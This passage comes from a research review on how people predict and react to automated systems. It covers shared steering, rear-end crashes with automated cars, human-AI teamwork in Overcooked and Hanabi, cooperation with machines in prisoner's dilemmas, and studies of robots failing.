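Before the experiment, Huijsing simulated what happens when the driver and the controller follow different paths. The average conflict was 0.012 Nm when they followed the same path and 0.009 to 0.019 Nm when one cut the corner slightly less. It rose to 0.083 to 0.090 Nm when one cut the corner sharply and the other swung wide. The simulated driver could not adapt as a person would, but the result suggests that a moderate path can suit many drivers without matching any of them exactly.

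A driver who lets go of the wheel produces no torque and so no conflict, which means a designer who only minimises conflict could end up with an inattentive driver. Huijsing's participants kept steering at level 1, with about 30% of the torque they used alone, but some found the task slightly boring. A designer could instead make the wheel stiffer to give the automation more authority, but Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, describe authority as a trade-off between better performance and drivers' acceptance. In an earlier system they discuss, authority changed with the car's distance from the lane centre, which increased the conflict torques.

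The Delft experiments took place in simulators, and Huijsing's road had no other traffic. Roozendaal warns in *Design and real-world evaluation of three types of haptic lane-keeping support systems* that it is unclear how far simulator results apply to real driving. On a real road, a driver may leave her usual path to avoid a pothole or a cyclist, and even a perfect copy of that path would then be wrong.

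### Why other drivers hit automated cars from behind

A driver following an automated car cannot feel its steering or ask it for an explanation. She has to predict what it will do from its movement and from her experience of other drivers. If it stops when she expects it to keep going, she may run into it.

Official US data contain many crashes that could have happened this way. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration analysis of crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. It includes 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles whose automated driving was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Of these, 31% were rear-end crashes, and the automated car was in front in 97% of those. When the car in front had no safety driver, it was stopped in 78% of cases, moving at a lower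 constant speed in 13% and slowing down in 9%.

These figures do not show that the cars stopped unexpectedly. Every car has to stop at red lights, and inattentive drivers run into human-driven cars there too. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) presents the same agency's data and states that it makes no claims about safety. To tell whether automated cars have an unusual problem, researchers need to know how often the same thing happens to human drivers over the same distance.

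*Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) used Californian data from 2014 to March 2020 for automated cars. For human drivers, it used a study that had put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars, which recorded even minor bumps. Companies testing automated cars have to report such bumps, but ordinary drivers often don't.

| Vehicles | Times hit from behind per million miles | 95% confidence interval |
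|---|---|---|
| All automated cars | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Cruise, in downtown San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Waymo, in Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Human drivers, everywhere | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |

Automated cars had nearly five times the rate of human drivers in all areas, and a little over twice the rate of human drivers in business and industrial areas. For Waymo alone, the difference that remained in the second comparison could be due to chance. Cruise's rate was far higher, but downtown San Francisco is probably busier than the average business area, so the table cannot show how much of the difference came from the way its cars drove. These figures are for much older software than today's.

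Other vehicles hit stopped automated cars more often than moving ones. Goodall concludes that where and when the cars stopped is a more plausible cause than unexpectedly hard braking. This makes sense, but hard braking could also explain some of the crashes with stopped cars. A car that brakes hard and comes to rest half a second before the impact counts as stopped, although its braking may have surprised the driver behind.

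### What the driver behind was expecting

*Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety* looks for violated expectations in individual crashes. Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues (2026) compared 555 crashes of Cruise and Waymo cars up to 2023 with 39,270 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They described each crash as a sequence of events, such as "makes right turn, stops, yields, second vehicle makes contact", and used software to group similar sequences.

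The clearest difference was in turns. When automated cars crashed while turning, another vehicle usually hit them from behind (89% of crashes in right turns and 83% in left turns). Human drivers who crashed while turning mostly collided at an angle with a vehicle from another direction. In one report, a Waymo car set off when the light turned green, then stopped to let oncoming traffic pass, and the car behind touched its bumper at about 5 miles per hour. The driver behind may well have seen it start and expected it to keep going.

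Andriola and colleagues conclude that violated expectations played a role in the 76 turning crashes and in another 36 in which vehicles crossed paths. These 112 crashes make up 20% of the 555, but the role of expectations in them is unproven. The researchers inferred what drivers expected from the type of crash and from short accounts by the companies, which had an interest in how those accounts read. Nobody asked the drivers behind what they had expected. Some may have been looking at their phones and would have hit a human-driven car just as easily. The researchers note that the accounts do not describe the cars' hesitation or people's responses to it.

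In most of the crossing crashes, the automated car wrongly relied on another driver to obey the law, and that driver ran a red light or a stop sign. In one of the exceptions, a Cruise car entered a junction on green and collided with a fire engine that had its emergency lights on. The fire crew could reasonably have expected the car to give way.

The report's introduction gives a much larger figure, citing a 2016 paper by Dixit and colleagues. It attributes more than 80% of crashes involving automated cars to other people who were at fault because the car did not behave as they expected. The paper used Californian data from September 2014 to November 2015, when such crashes were rare. By the end of October 2015, Google's cars had been in only 11 crashes while driving themselves. The figure is weak evidence about today's cars, and it is easier to establish who was at fault than what they expected.

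Some people hit automated cars on purpose. Andriola and colleagues found many accounts of people trying to damage or disable the cars, and more predictable driving would not prevent these attempts.

### Driving more like people

If hesitation causes some of these crashes, a car that drives more like the human drivers around it might avoid them. Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). They now cross a double line to get past a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. One person described a car slowing down at a junction without stopping completely. EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style* adds that passengers have noticed less hesitation and closer passes around obstacles.

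Passing the truck is easy to defend, because drivers are also not supposed to obstruct traffic, and a car that waited behind it indefinitely would surprise other drivers. But assertive driving is not always predictable. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns, which people in the next lane are unlikely to expect from any car.

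Incomplete stops at stop signs are harder to judge because people around the car expect different things. The driver behind may expect the car to roll through the junction, while a pedestrian relies on it to stop. If the driver is wrong, the result is probably a dented bumper, but a pedestrian who is wrong may be badly hurt. Traffic law also helps strangers predict each other, and every car that ignores a stop sign makes those predictions less reliable.

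The safety figures suggest that caution helps, though they do not isolate its effect. Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers did. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. Cautious turning may help explain this if it replaces angled collisions with gentle rear-end bumps. Andriola and colleagues also found far fewer injuries in the automated cars' crashes, although part of the difference arises because companies report even minor contact.

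Wilkins argues in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that more human-like driving undermines the safety case for automated cars. It could, but Waymo's overall figures don't show whether it does, because they combine miles driven in the old and new styles. A better test would compare how often other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars, and how often Waymo's cars endangered pedestrians and cyclists, on the same streets before and after the change.

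Automated cars could also become more predictable without becoming less careful. The Waymo car confused the driver behind it by starting on green and then stopping. Had it waited at the line until the oncoming traffic had passed, it would have been just as cautious, and she would have had less reason to think it was leaving. The wait might have annoyed her, but she would have stayed a safe distance back.

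### Signals to pedestrians

Pedestrians often look for a driver's face or a wave before they cross, and a driverless car offers neither. Some designers want to replace these signals with lights or text on the outside of the car. Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues tested how people manage without a visible driver in a 2016 field study, *Ghost Driver*. They hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and recorded 67 people who met the apparently empty car at a crossing or a traffic circle. Pedestrians generally dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out. They could apparently learn most of what they needed from the car's movement. Braking early enough for pedestrians to notice is a simple form of legible motion.

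Pedestrians may come to rely too much on a display that signals when a car is giving way. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah and colleagues had 60 people cross a virtual road 50 times each. On some trials, a display on the approaching car lit up when the car was giving way. People trusted the car more with the display, and they crossed earlier when it lit up before the car began to brake than when it lit up afterwards. In two trials, the display lit up although the car was not going to stop. The first time, 35% of participants walked onto the road.

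Crash reports give little sign so far that pedestrians often misjudge automated cars. Only 18 of the 555 crashes that Andriola and colleagues analysed involved a pedestrian or a cyclist, which may reflect how carefully the cars drive around them. The researchers still recommend studying whether a turning car that stops very cautiously for a pedestrian could surprise the driver behind. A display on the front of the car would not help that driver, and a second pedestrian might take a message meant for the first as a sign that it was safe to step into the next lane.

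## Cooperation and competition with machines in games

Before players move in a game, researchers can ask them what they expect the machine to do, whereas investigators of a crash can only infer what the driver following an automated car expected. Researchers also decide how to award points in a game, so they can give a person and a machine either the same goal or partly conflicting goals, and test whether predicting each other helps in both cases.

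### Habits that only a copy understands

The programs that beat people at Go and StarCraft learned largely through self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and keeps whatever raises its score. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, asked whether this method also produces good teammates. They argued that self-play works in competitive games partly because an opponent's mistakes can only help the program. In one of their examples, the program picks a move that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it picks the move that earns the team 8 points if its partner replies perfectly, but the team gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

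Self-play also produces habits that work only because both players share them. Carroll and colleagues studied these in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. In one kitchen, the cooks walk around a central counter. Two copies of a program never collide if both always walk in the same direction, so self-play can settle on either clockwise or anticlockwise. People don't always walk in one direction, and when they met one of these programs head-on, it kept bumping into them until they gave way. In another kitchen, the program used only one of the two pots, and it stood waiting for its human partner to serve soup from that pot while she was filling the other.

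To build a better teammate, the researchers recorded people playing together, trained a simple model to imitate them, and trained a new program with that model as its partner. Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one of three programs. The new program scored significantly higher than the other two, one trained only with copies of itself and the other only with a group of similar programs. Its advantage came from a better model of what its partner would do, since it did not imitate people itself. The gap was smaller than in simulations, probably because participants adapted to the other programs' habits, for example by learning which corner to keep out of.

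### A good score with an unwelcome partner

The card game Hanabi depends even more on reading a partner's intentions. Two players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds her cards facing outwards, so she sees her partner's hand but not her own. She can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or number in her partner's hand. A third wrong play ends the game, and the best possible score is 25.

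Experienced players read more into a hint than its literal meaning. If a partner uses a hint on a single card, the player should probably play that card. Programs that learn through self-play invent their own codes. Carroll and colleagues mention some that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a code that a person could not guess.

A training method called Other-Play was designed to prevent such private codes. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with an Other-Play program and three with SmartBot, which follows rules written by hand. The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and felt they understood it better. Three participants scored 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three expressed the strongest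 possible preference for SmartBot, even though their three-game totals were higher with Other-Play (57, 68 and 70) than with SmartBot (28, 48 and 35).

SmartBot was probably popular largely because it follows common human conventions, and 19 of the 29 participants rated themselves as experienced players. These players disliked Other-Play more than the novices did. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some participants found Other-Play undemanding only because they had given up working with it.

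### Whether a partner still has to play like a person

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight Hanabi programs with 241 people, each of whom played with two of them. SmartBot, which follows hand-written human conventions, and Other-Play got similar ratings for teamwork. The strong preference for SmartBot found in 2021 may therefore have depended on that study's small group of mostly experienced players.

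Some of the highest ratings went to programs trained with Off-Belief Learning. At the first level of this method, a program learns to treat its partner's past moves as random, so it relies on the literal meaning of hints. At each further level, it assumes that its partner plays like a program at the level below. Any conventions therefore build on these literal meanings, which people also understand, rather than on an arbitrary code.

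The team's score explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings, once the researchers excluded a program that played at random. People cared more about moves that looked senseless. They could press a button to flag their partner's last move as questionable. In 43% of the cases where they flagged a card the program had played, the program could already have worked out that the card was unplayable. Programs rarely made this mistake when they played with each other. People might prefer a program that avoided such blunders, even if its average score stayed the same. The study did not include programs that imitate people, because their developers had not released them.

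How often a person plays cards successfully can also show how much she learns from her partner's hints. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) gives an example in which eight unseen cards fit everything a player knows about one of her cards, and only three are playable. If the hints carry only their literal meaning, playing the card will fail 62.5% of the time. When plays fail less often than calculated this way, the partner must have chosen hints based on more than their literal content.

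Fukushima and colleagues applied this to recordings from a 2017 experiment in which people had played with three programs.

| How the program chose its hints | Failures predicted from literal meaning | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning about intentions | 40.6% | 34.4% |
| By the move it intended the person to make (the better of two versions) | 38.5% | 14.4% |

Two participants supplied more than half of the plays, but the programs' ranking also held when the researchers compared each person's games with different programs. The result shows that people do better with a partner that takes their next move into account when choosing hints, but not that they understood why. If a program points only to playable cards, someone who plays whatever it points to will succeed without any theory about its intentions.

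In Overcooked, programs can now work well with people without having learned from them. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a program in many randomly generated kitchens. Its partners were six other programs, each saved at early, middle and late stages of training, so it trained with beginners as well as experts with different habits. It also had to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, including its partner's next step.

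Seventy-three people then each played with this program and five others in one of two kitchens. The new program scored highest, and people found it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. It had not trained in these kitchens, although four of the other programs had. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the performance that self-play programs lose with human partners, and this result supports that suggestion.

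The experiment shows that a program can adapt to people without playing like them. It did not test whether recordings of people would still help, because none of the six programs had learned from them. Researchers often rank programs by how well they work with simulated partners, and *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether the rankings hold with human partners.

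Being a good partner takes more than imitating the way people talk, which a language model can do easily. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs of players took turns describing ambiguous figures made of geometric shapes so that their partner could pick out the right one. Each pair described the same ten figures five times. Pairs of people went from 81% correct in the first round to 93% in the last, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 copies went from 56% to 99%, but still used more than 50 words per description. Pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 started at 54% and reached only about 70%.

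People tended to compare the figures to things such as an ice skater, whereas the model described triangles and angles. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore told GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Its partners now took it for a human 59% of the time, up from 12%, and its descriptions were as short as a person's. Accuracy rose a little but stayed well below that of human pairs. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and the model interpret the figures differently. If so, a human style could mislead people into expecting the model to see the figures as they do.

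### When expecting cooperation makes defection pay

In all these games, the partners win or lose together, so neither gains by misleading the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players whose interests are partly shared and partly opposed choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) used this version in some of its tests. The person's points come first and the machine's second.

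| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Person defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect, but each can gain by defecting. Suppose the person thinks the machine will cooperate with probability p. On average, she will earn

cooperating: 3p

defecting: 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

Defecting therefore earns her 1 + p more. If she is sure that the machine will defect, she gains 1 point by defecting. If she correctly predicts that it will cooperate, she gains 2. Her gain from defecting therefore increases the more she can rely on the machine to cooperate.

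This calculation assumes that she cares only about her own points. Many people return a partner's cooperation even when they would earn more by not doing so. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they do the same for a machine. The researchers tested 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people in the United States from a 2021 study by Karpus and others. Everyone played a single game for money and knew whether their partner was a person or an AI.

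Some participants played a prisoner's dilemma and others a trust game. In the trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for herself with nothing for her partner. She already knows that her partner trusted her, so she has no reason to defect out of fear.

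| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: expected cooperation | 59% | 51% | 48% | 45% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated, among those who expected cooperation | 71% | 54% | 73% | 70% |
| Trust game: second player cooperated | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |

The American participants had fairly accurate expectations of the AI. The researchers made it cooperate as often as people had in the same role, which was 49% of the time in the American prisoner's dilemma, and 51% of participants predicted that it would cooperate. But participants still took advantage of it. In the trust game, about two-thirds kept everything for themselves when an AI had trusted them, compared with a quarter when a person had. A better mental model would not have prevented this, because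 they already expected the AI to cooperate about as often as it did.

People's feelings about exploiting their partner may explain part of the difference between the countries. On a scale from 0 to 6, those who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. But they gave these ratings after seeing the result, so the ratings do not show that expecting to feel guilty deterred anyone from exploiting the AI.

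Karpus and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that people in Japan do not exploit machines more than they exploit humans. In the trust game, Japanese participants cooperated with the AI 10 percentage points less often than with a person, and with groups of this size a real difference of 10 points could easily fail to reach significance. There is much stronger evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least for the trust game.

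### Machines that announce their plans

People who play the same partner repeatedly have more to lose by defecting, but they still have to settle on a way of cooperating. Crandall and colleagues compared 25 programs for repeated games and chose S++, which performed best overall. S++ selects from a set of strategies, some of which propose a division of the points and punish a partner who departs from it, while others try to take the larger share. It drops strategies that seem unable to reach its target payoff, which it adjusts as it plays.

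S++ soon learned to cooperate with a copy of itself, but S++ and its human partners cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did not consistently cooperate with each other either. The researchers then built S#, a version that could send messages to its partner at the start of each round. The messages came from a fixed list and described its current strategy, for example by proposing cooperation or making a threat. S# also took its partner's proposals into account when choosing a strategy.

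In the last of three studies with people, 66 volunteers played three kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the players could send messages, mutual cooperation doubled, both between two people and between a person and the program S#. People found the program's intentions about as clear as a human partner's, although it sent more threats and expressions of hatred, and less praise, than people did.

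Like legible motion in a robot's reach, the messages revealed early what the program was trying to achieve. They were usually true, because S# derived them from the strategy it was about to follow. Human players often broke their word. Some also abandoned cooperation after it had begun to work, and nearly always earned less as a result. Crandall and colleagues calculated that if people had been as honest and loyal as S#, two people would have cooperated nearly as often as two copies of S#, the most successful pairing.

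However, the screen did not show who the partner was, and many participants could not tell S# from a person. They may have accepted its proposals partly because they thought a person was making them.

### What changes when people know

Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and others tested this directly in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot. The researchers told some participants truthfully which one they were playing with, and told others the opposite. Bots that participants believed were people got more cooperation than real people did, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots. Participants did not overcome their initial bias against bots, even over many rounds with a cooperative one.

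Here, a correct belief about the machine made cooperation less likely. People may have expected a bot to be less cooperative, or they may have cared less about treating it fairly. The trust game makes the second explanation more plausible, because the Americans knew that the AI had cooperated and still took the money. But the trust game lasted only one round, and in a repeated game, doubts about what the bot will do next could also affect cooperation.

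Hiding the bot's identity would restore cooperation only by deceiving people, but other signals might help without deception. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* reports an experiment in which American and Japanese participants cooperated 41% of the time with humans from a different culture and 34% of the time with machines presented as being from a different culture. The partner's displays of emotion made a bigger difference. Averaged over human and machine partners, cooperation was 45% when the displays suggested a cooperative partner and 29% when they suggested a competitive one. Such displays are useful to people only if they match what the machine does next, since a machine that signalled cooperation before defecting would be exploiting its partner's theory of mind.

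### What people expect of language models

Players who face a language model for the first time have not seen how it plays. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) examined their expectations with a guessing game called the beauty contest. In the best-known version, everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice about 33. But if everyone works this out and chooses 33, the best choice falls to 22. Repeating the same reasoning lowers it to 15 and eventually to 0.

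People chose zero more often against language models than against other people, especially if they were good at strategic reasoning. Eleven participants who chose zero against the models explained why. Six said the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected them to cooperate, since everyone who chooses zero shares the prize. People can therefore make the same prediction whether they see the model as a calculating opponent or a helpful partner, but these views would lead to different predictions in a prisoner's dilemma. Eleven explanations are too few to show how common each view is.

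Choosing zero wins only if the others also choose numbers close to zero. Suppose nine opponents choose 20 and one person chooses 0. The average is 18, so the target is two-thirds of that, or 12. Her opponents are closer to the target, so she loses. She would have won if she had chosen 12.

Other experiments from 2025 suggest that it was risky to expect perfect rationality from the models of the time. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had language models play rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma under the same conditions as people in earlier studies. Like people, the models changed their moves depending on how the last round had gone, and they cooperated more when they might meet the same partner again. But they followed these habits more rigidly than people do and responded less to changes in the game.

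Someone would therefore have been right to expect a model to cooperate more in a repeated game, but not to expect it to play perfectly. Current models reason much better, so they may now be closer to the perfect play that some players expected. Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily lead a model to choose zero, though. If it had information that its opponents were people, and that people rarely choose zero, its best choice would be a higher number.

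One of these studies measured expectations and the other measured behaviour, in different games, so they do not test whether people can predict a particular model. Researchers could combine the two measurements by paying people for correctly predicting a named model's move in each round, then showing them what it did. This could show whether people who learn to predict the model cooperate with it more or exploit it more.

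### When it pays a machine to be predictable

In Overcooked, where partners share the points, a program loses nothing by showing that it is about to walk clockwise, because its partner can use this only to keep out of the way. In rock, paper, scissors, one player's win is the other's loss. A person who works out the rule by which a model changes its moves can beat it repeatedly, so the model would do best to choose at random.

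In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the effect of a machine's predictability depends on what the person can predict. Suppose that after each round there is a 90% chance of another, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. With the points in the earlier table, a person who always cooperates with a cooperative machine earns about 30 points. If she always defects, her earnings depend on how the machine responds.

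| Machine's response to the first defection | Person always cooperates | Person always defects |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps cooperating | 30 | 50 |
| It defects in every later round | 30 | 14 |

Both machines are easy to predict, but only the first is worth exploiting. If a person always defects against the second, she gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. This deters her only if she believes the machine will retaliate. If she thinks the probability of retaliation is r, defecting earns her 14r + 50(1 − r) points on average, which is less than the 30 from cooperating only when r is above about 56%. A machine with a firm policy of retaliation should therefore make that policy known, as S# did with its threats. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* describes how a robot controlled by S# could offer to take turns getting the more valuable blocks and back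 up the offer with a threat to punish.

Retaliation deters defection only if the players are likely to meet again. With these points, if the chance of another round is below 50%, a player can expect to score more by defecting, even against a machine that answers one defection by defecting for the rest of the game. Under that rule, a single mistaken defection would also end cooperation permanently.

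Karpus and colleagues compare the prisoner's dilemma to two cars that meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. They can pass each other safely if both slow down, but if one driver pushes on, the other has to brake hard. A driver who knows that an automated car will always brake can push on every time, and she will probably never meet the same car again. The car could not threaten to keep going without risking a crash. If many drivers behave like the Americans in the trust game, a cautious car may have to wait longer as people get better at predicting it, unless traffic law penalises drivers who push past.

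## What happens when a machine violates expectations

A driver who has pushed past a dozen automated cars expects the next one to brake as well. If it keeps going, she may conclude that this car is faulty or that all of them now drive more assertively. Only the second conclusion would stop her from trying again.

An expectation violation is different from an error. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira et al., 2025) describes 101 recorded conversations with a social robot or a voice assistant. Two coders marked 414 moments when the machine departed from its design, for example by interrupting the user, but only 224 when the user broke in to correct it. People let many errors pass. They may also object to a machine that is working as designed if they expected something else.

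### A theory of surprises

The communication researcher Judee Burgoon began developing expectancy violations theory in the 1970s to explain how people react when someone stands closer or further away than they expect. According to EBSCO's *Expectancy Violations Theory*, people form expectations from experience, cultural norms and their relationship with the other person. A departure from these expectations catches their attention and can cause an emotional reaction. They then work out what it means and judge whether it is good or bad.

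That judgement depends partly on how rewarding the other person is, meaning what one could gain or lose from dealing with them. According to First Look's *Expectancy Violations Theory*, a textbook summary, rewarding people can become more attractive and persuasive by doing something unexpected whose meaning is unclear. Usually, though, the behaviour matters more than who did it. Suppose a hospital robot stops unusually close to people. A nurse who relies on it for medicines may find this attentive, while a visitor may find it threatening. But if the robot runs over someone's foot, its usefulness will hardly affect how they judge it.

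The theory predicts that people judge good behaviour more favourably when it surprises them, and bad behaviour more harshly. A robot known for clumsiness should therefore rise more in people's opinion after handing over a cup neatly than a robot known for skill, and fall less after dropping it. These predictions concern only what people think of the machine, and someone delighted by a robot's unexpected skill can still have no idea when it will fail.

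### Expecting too much or too little

Komatsu and Yamada (2011), in *Adaptation gap hypothesis*, applied a similar idea to machines. They defined

adaptation gap = ability perceived after use − ability expected beforehand.

Researchers predicted that people would be disappointed and stop using a machine that fell short of their expectations (a negative gap), but would stay interested in one that exceeded them (a positive gap). If the machine matched their expectations, they would see it as just an instrument.

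To test this, they had 20 students play a video game in which one of three hills hid a gold coin. In each of 100 rounds, a robot suggested a hill by barking or beeping. Ten students played with AIBO, a robot dog, and ten with a robot made of Lego. Both robots were right 60% of the time.

| Students | Ability expected | Ability perceived | Change in impression score (maximum 63) |
|---|---|---|---|
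| 9 with a positive gap | 42.6% | 63.4% | +4.9 |
| 10 with a negative gap | 68.7% | 51.0% | −3.4 |

The result fits the prediction but does not show that the gap caused the change. Komatsu and Yamada grouped the students afterwards by the ratings the students gave, so a student who had come to like her robot might have rated both its ability and her impression of it more highly. The two measures also overlap, because the researchers measured impressions by asking about confidence in the robot and willingness to leave important tasks to it, which depend on how able it seems.

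Komatsu and Yamada's main example of a negative gap is a robot that looks human but speaks and moves like a machine. But in their experiment, the robot's appearance made no significant difference to what students expected. The average gap was −1.9 for the dog and +4.9 for the Lego robot, but it varied so much between students that the experiment, with ten students per robot, could have detected only a very large difference. People may also infer very little from a dog's body about a robot's ability to find coins.

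Researchers can get better evidence by setting the expectations themselves. Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, raised or lowered the expectations of 24 people before they met a robot pet. Those with low expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent. The opposite result was plausible, since people often see what they expect to see. But the study was too small to show how large the benefit is.

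Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025), in *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, set expectations with two-minute videos of a robot working in a restaurant. The robot did everything well in one version, while in the other it misunderstood customers, behaved rudely and shut down mid-task. The researchers confirmed with 208 people that the videos produced high and low expectations, then showed them to other people, followed by a new scene in which the robot failed.

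Half of these viewers heard the robot explain its failure. With Furhat, a talking head with a projected face, the explanation improved people's opinions of the robot, especially if their expectations were low. With the humanoid Pepper, it made little difference. People who expected little of Furhat may have been pleasantly surprised that it recognised what had gone wrong. However, the viewers with low expectations had already seen it fail, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of low expectations from that of watching earlier failures.

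A manufacturer that undersells its robots can spare people disappointment, but it can also make them reject good advice. A robot can pleasantly surprise only people who expect too little of it. A student who expected the coin-finding robot to be right 60% of the time would have had an accurate mental model and no adaptation gap. A student who expected it to be right 20% of the time, less often than a random guess, would have had good reason to ignore it and might never have noticed how useful it was.

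### Failing in the same way or in different ways

After a first failure, people expect the machine to fail again, and they may mind less if it fails in a way they already know. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested this with 54 people, who each solved six picture puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot placed four pieces of each puzzle and the person placed three. The first puzzle went smoothly, but in the second, fourth and sixth the robot failed in one of three ways:

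- It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece.
- It put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged.
- It did not close its gripper properly, then carried on as if it were holding the piece.

Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each type once. The robot reacted differently each time. In one reaction, it showed no awareness of the failure. In another, it said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary. In the third, it named the failure, apologised and corrected any missing or misplaced piece itself. The order varied between participants.

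The first failure caused most of the decline in trust and perceived intelligence. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale, and perceived intelligence from 4.67 to 4.19 on a five-point scale. Both scores started near the maximum, so they had little room to rise.

Tabatabaei and colleagues write in their summary that repeated identical failures reduced trust and perceived intelligence less than varied failures did. Their results support this only weakly. The table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of failure sequence had no effect.

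| Identical compared with varied failures | Trust | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| After the second failure | 0.39 | Just under 0.05 |
| After the third failure | 0.38 | 0.84 |

The only significant difference was in perceived intelligence after the second failure. At 1.97 standard errors, it was just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The researchers made four comparisons after individual failures. If these were independent and the sequence had no effect, there would be a 19% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁴). Trust scores tended in the expected direction but did not differ significantly at any point. With only 18 people in one group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

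Tabatabaei and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference in perceived intelligence. People may have learned what to expect, or they may have blamed a repeated failure on a single faulty part, while varied failures suggested that the whole robot was unreliable. Either way, the difference should have grown after the third failure, when people had more of a pattern to learn and more evidence about the robot, but it disappeared.

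The robot's changing reactions may have made learning harder. A participant who saw three missed grasps could have known by the sixth puzzle which piece the robot would fail to pick up, but not whether it would notice. Nobody asked participants what they expected next, so the experiment cannot show whether they had learned the pattern. Other research that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite gives better evidence of such learning. Professional dancers came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its habits, and logistics staff came to trust an imperfect planning system as they learned to adjust its suggestions.

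Whether the robot acknowledged its failures had a much clearer effect than the order in which they happened. After a missed grasp or a misplaced piece, people trusted the robot significantly more if it acknowledged the problem, even if it couldn't identify exactly what was wrong. Without an acknowledgement, some people didn't know what to do. One participant said the misplaced piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". Acknowledgement made no significant difference after a freeze, which many people took for thinking time.

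The instructions may explain part of this effect. The researchers told all participants beforehand that the robot could detect some of its mistakes and would try to correct those it fully detected. When the robot carried on silently, it violated an expectation the researchers had just created. People who had never heard that it could detect its mistakes might have minded the silence less.

Tabatabaei and colleagues also conclude that a severe failure harms trust more when it follows a mild one, as expectancy violations theory would predict. This conclusion requires an interaction between the severity of the current failure and that of the previous one. Both affected trust, but their interaction was not significant (p = 0.19).

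### Following a robot that has already failed

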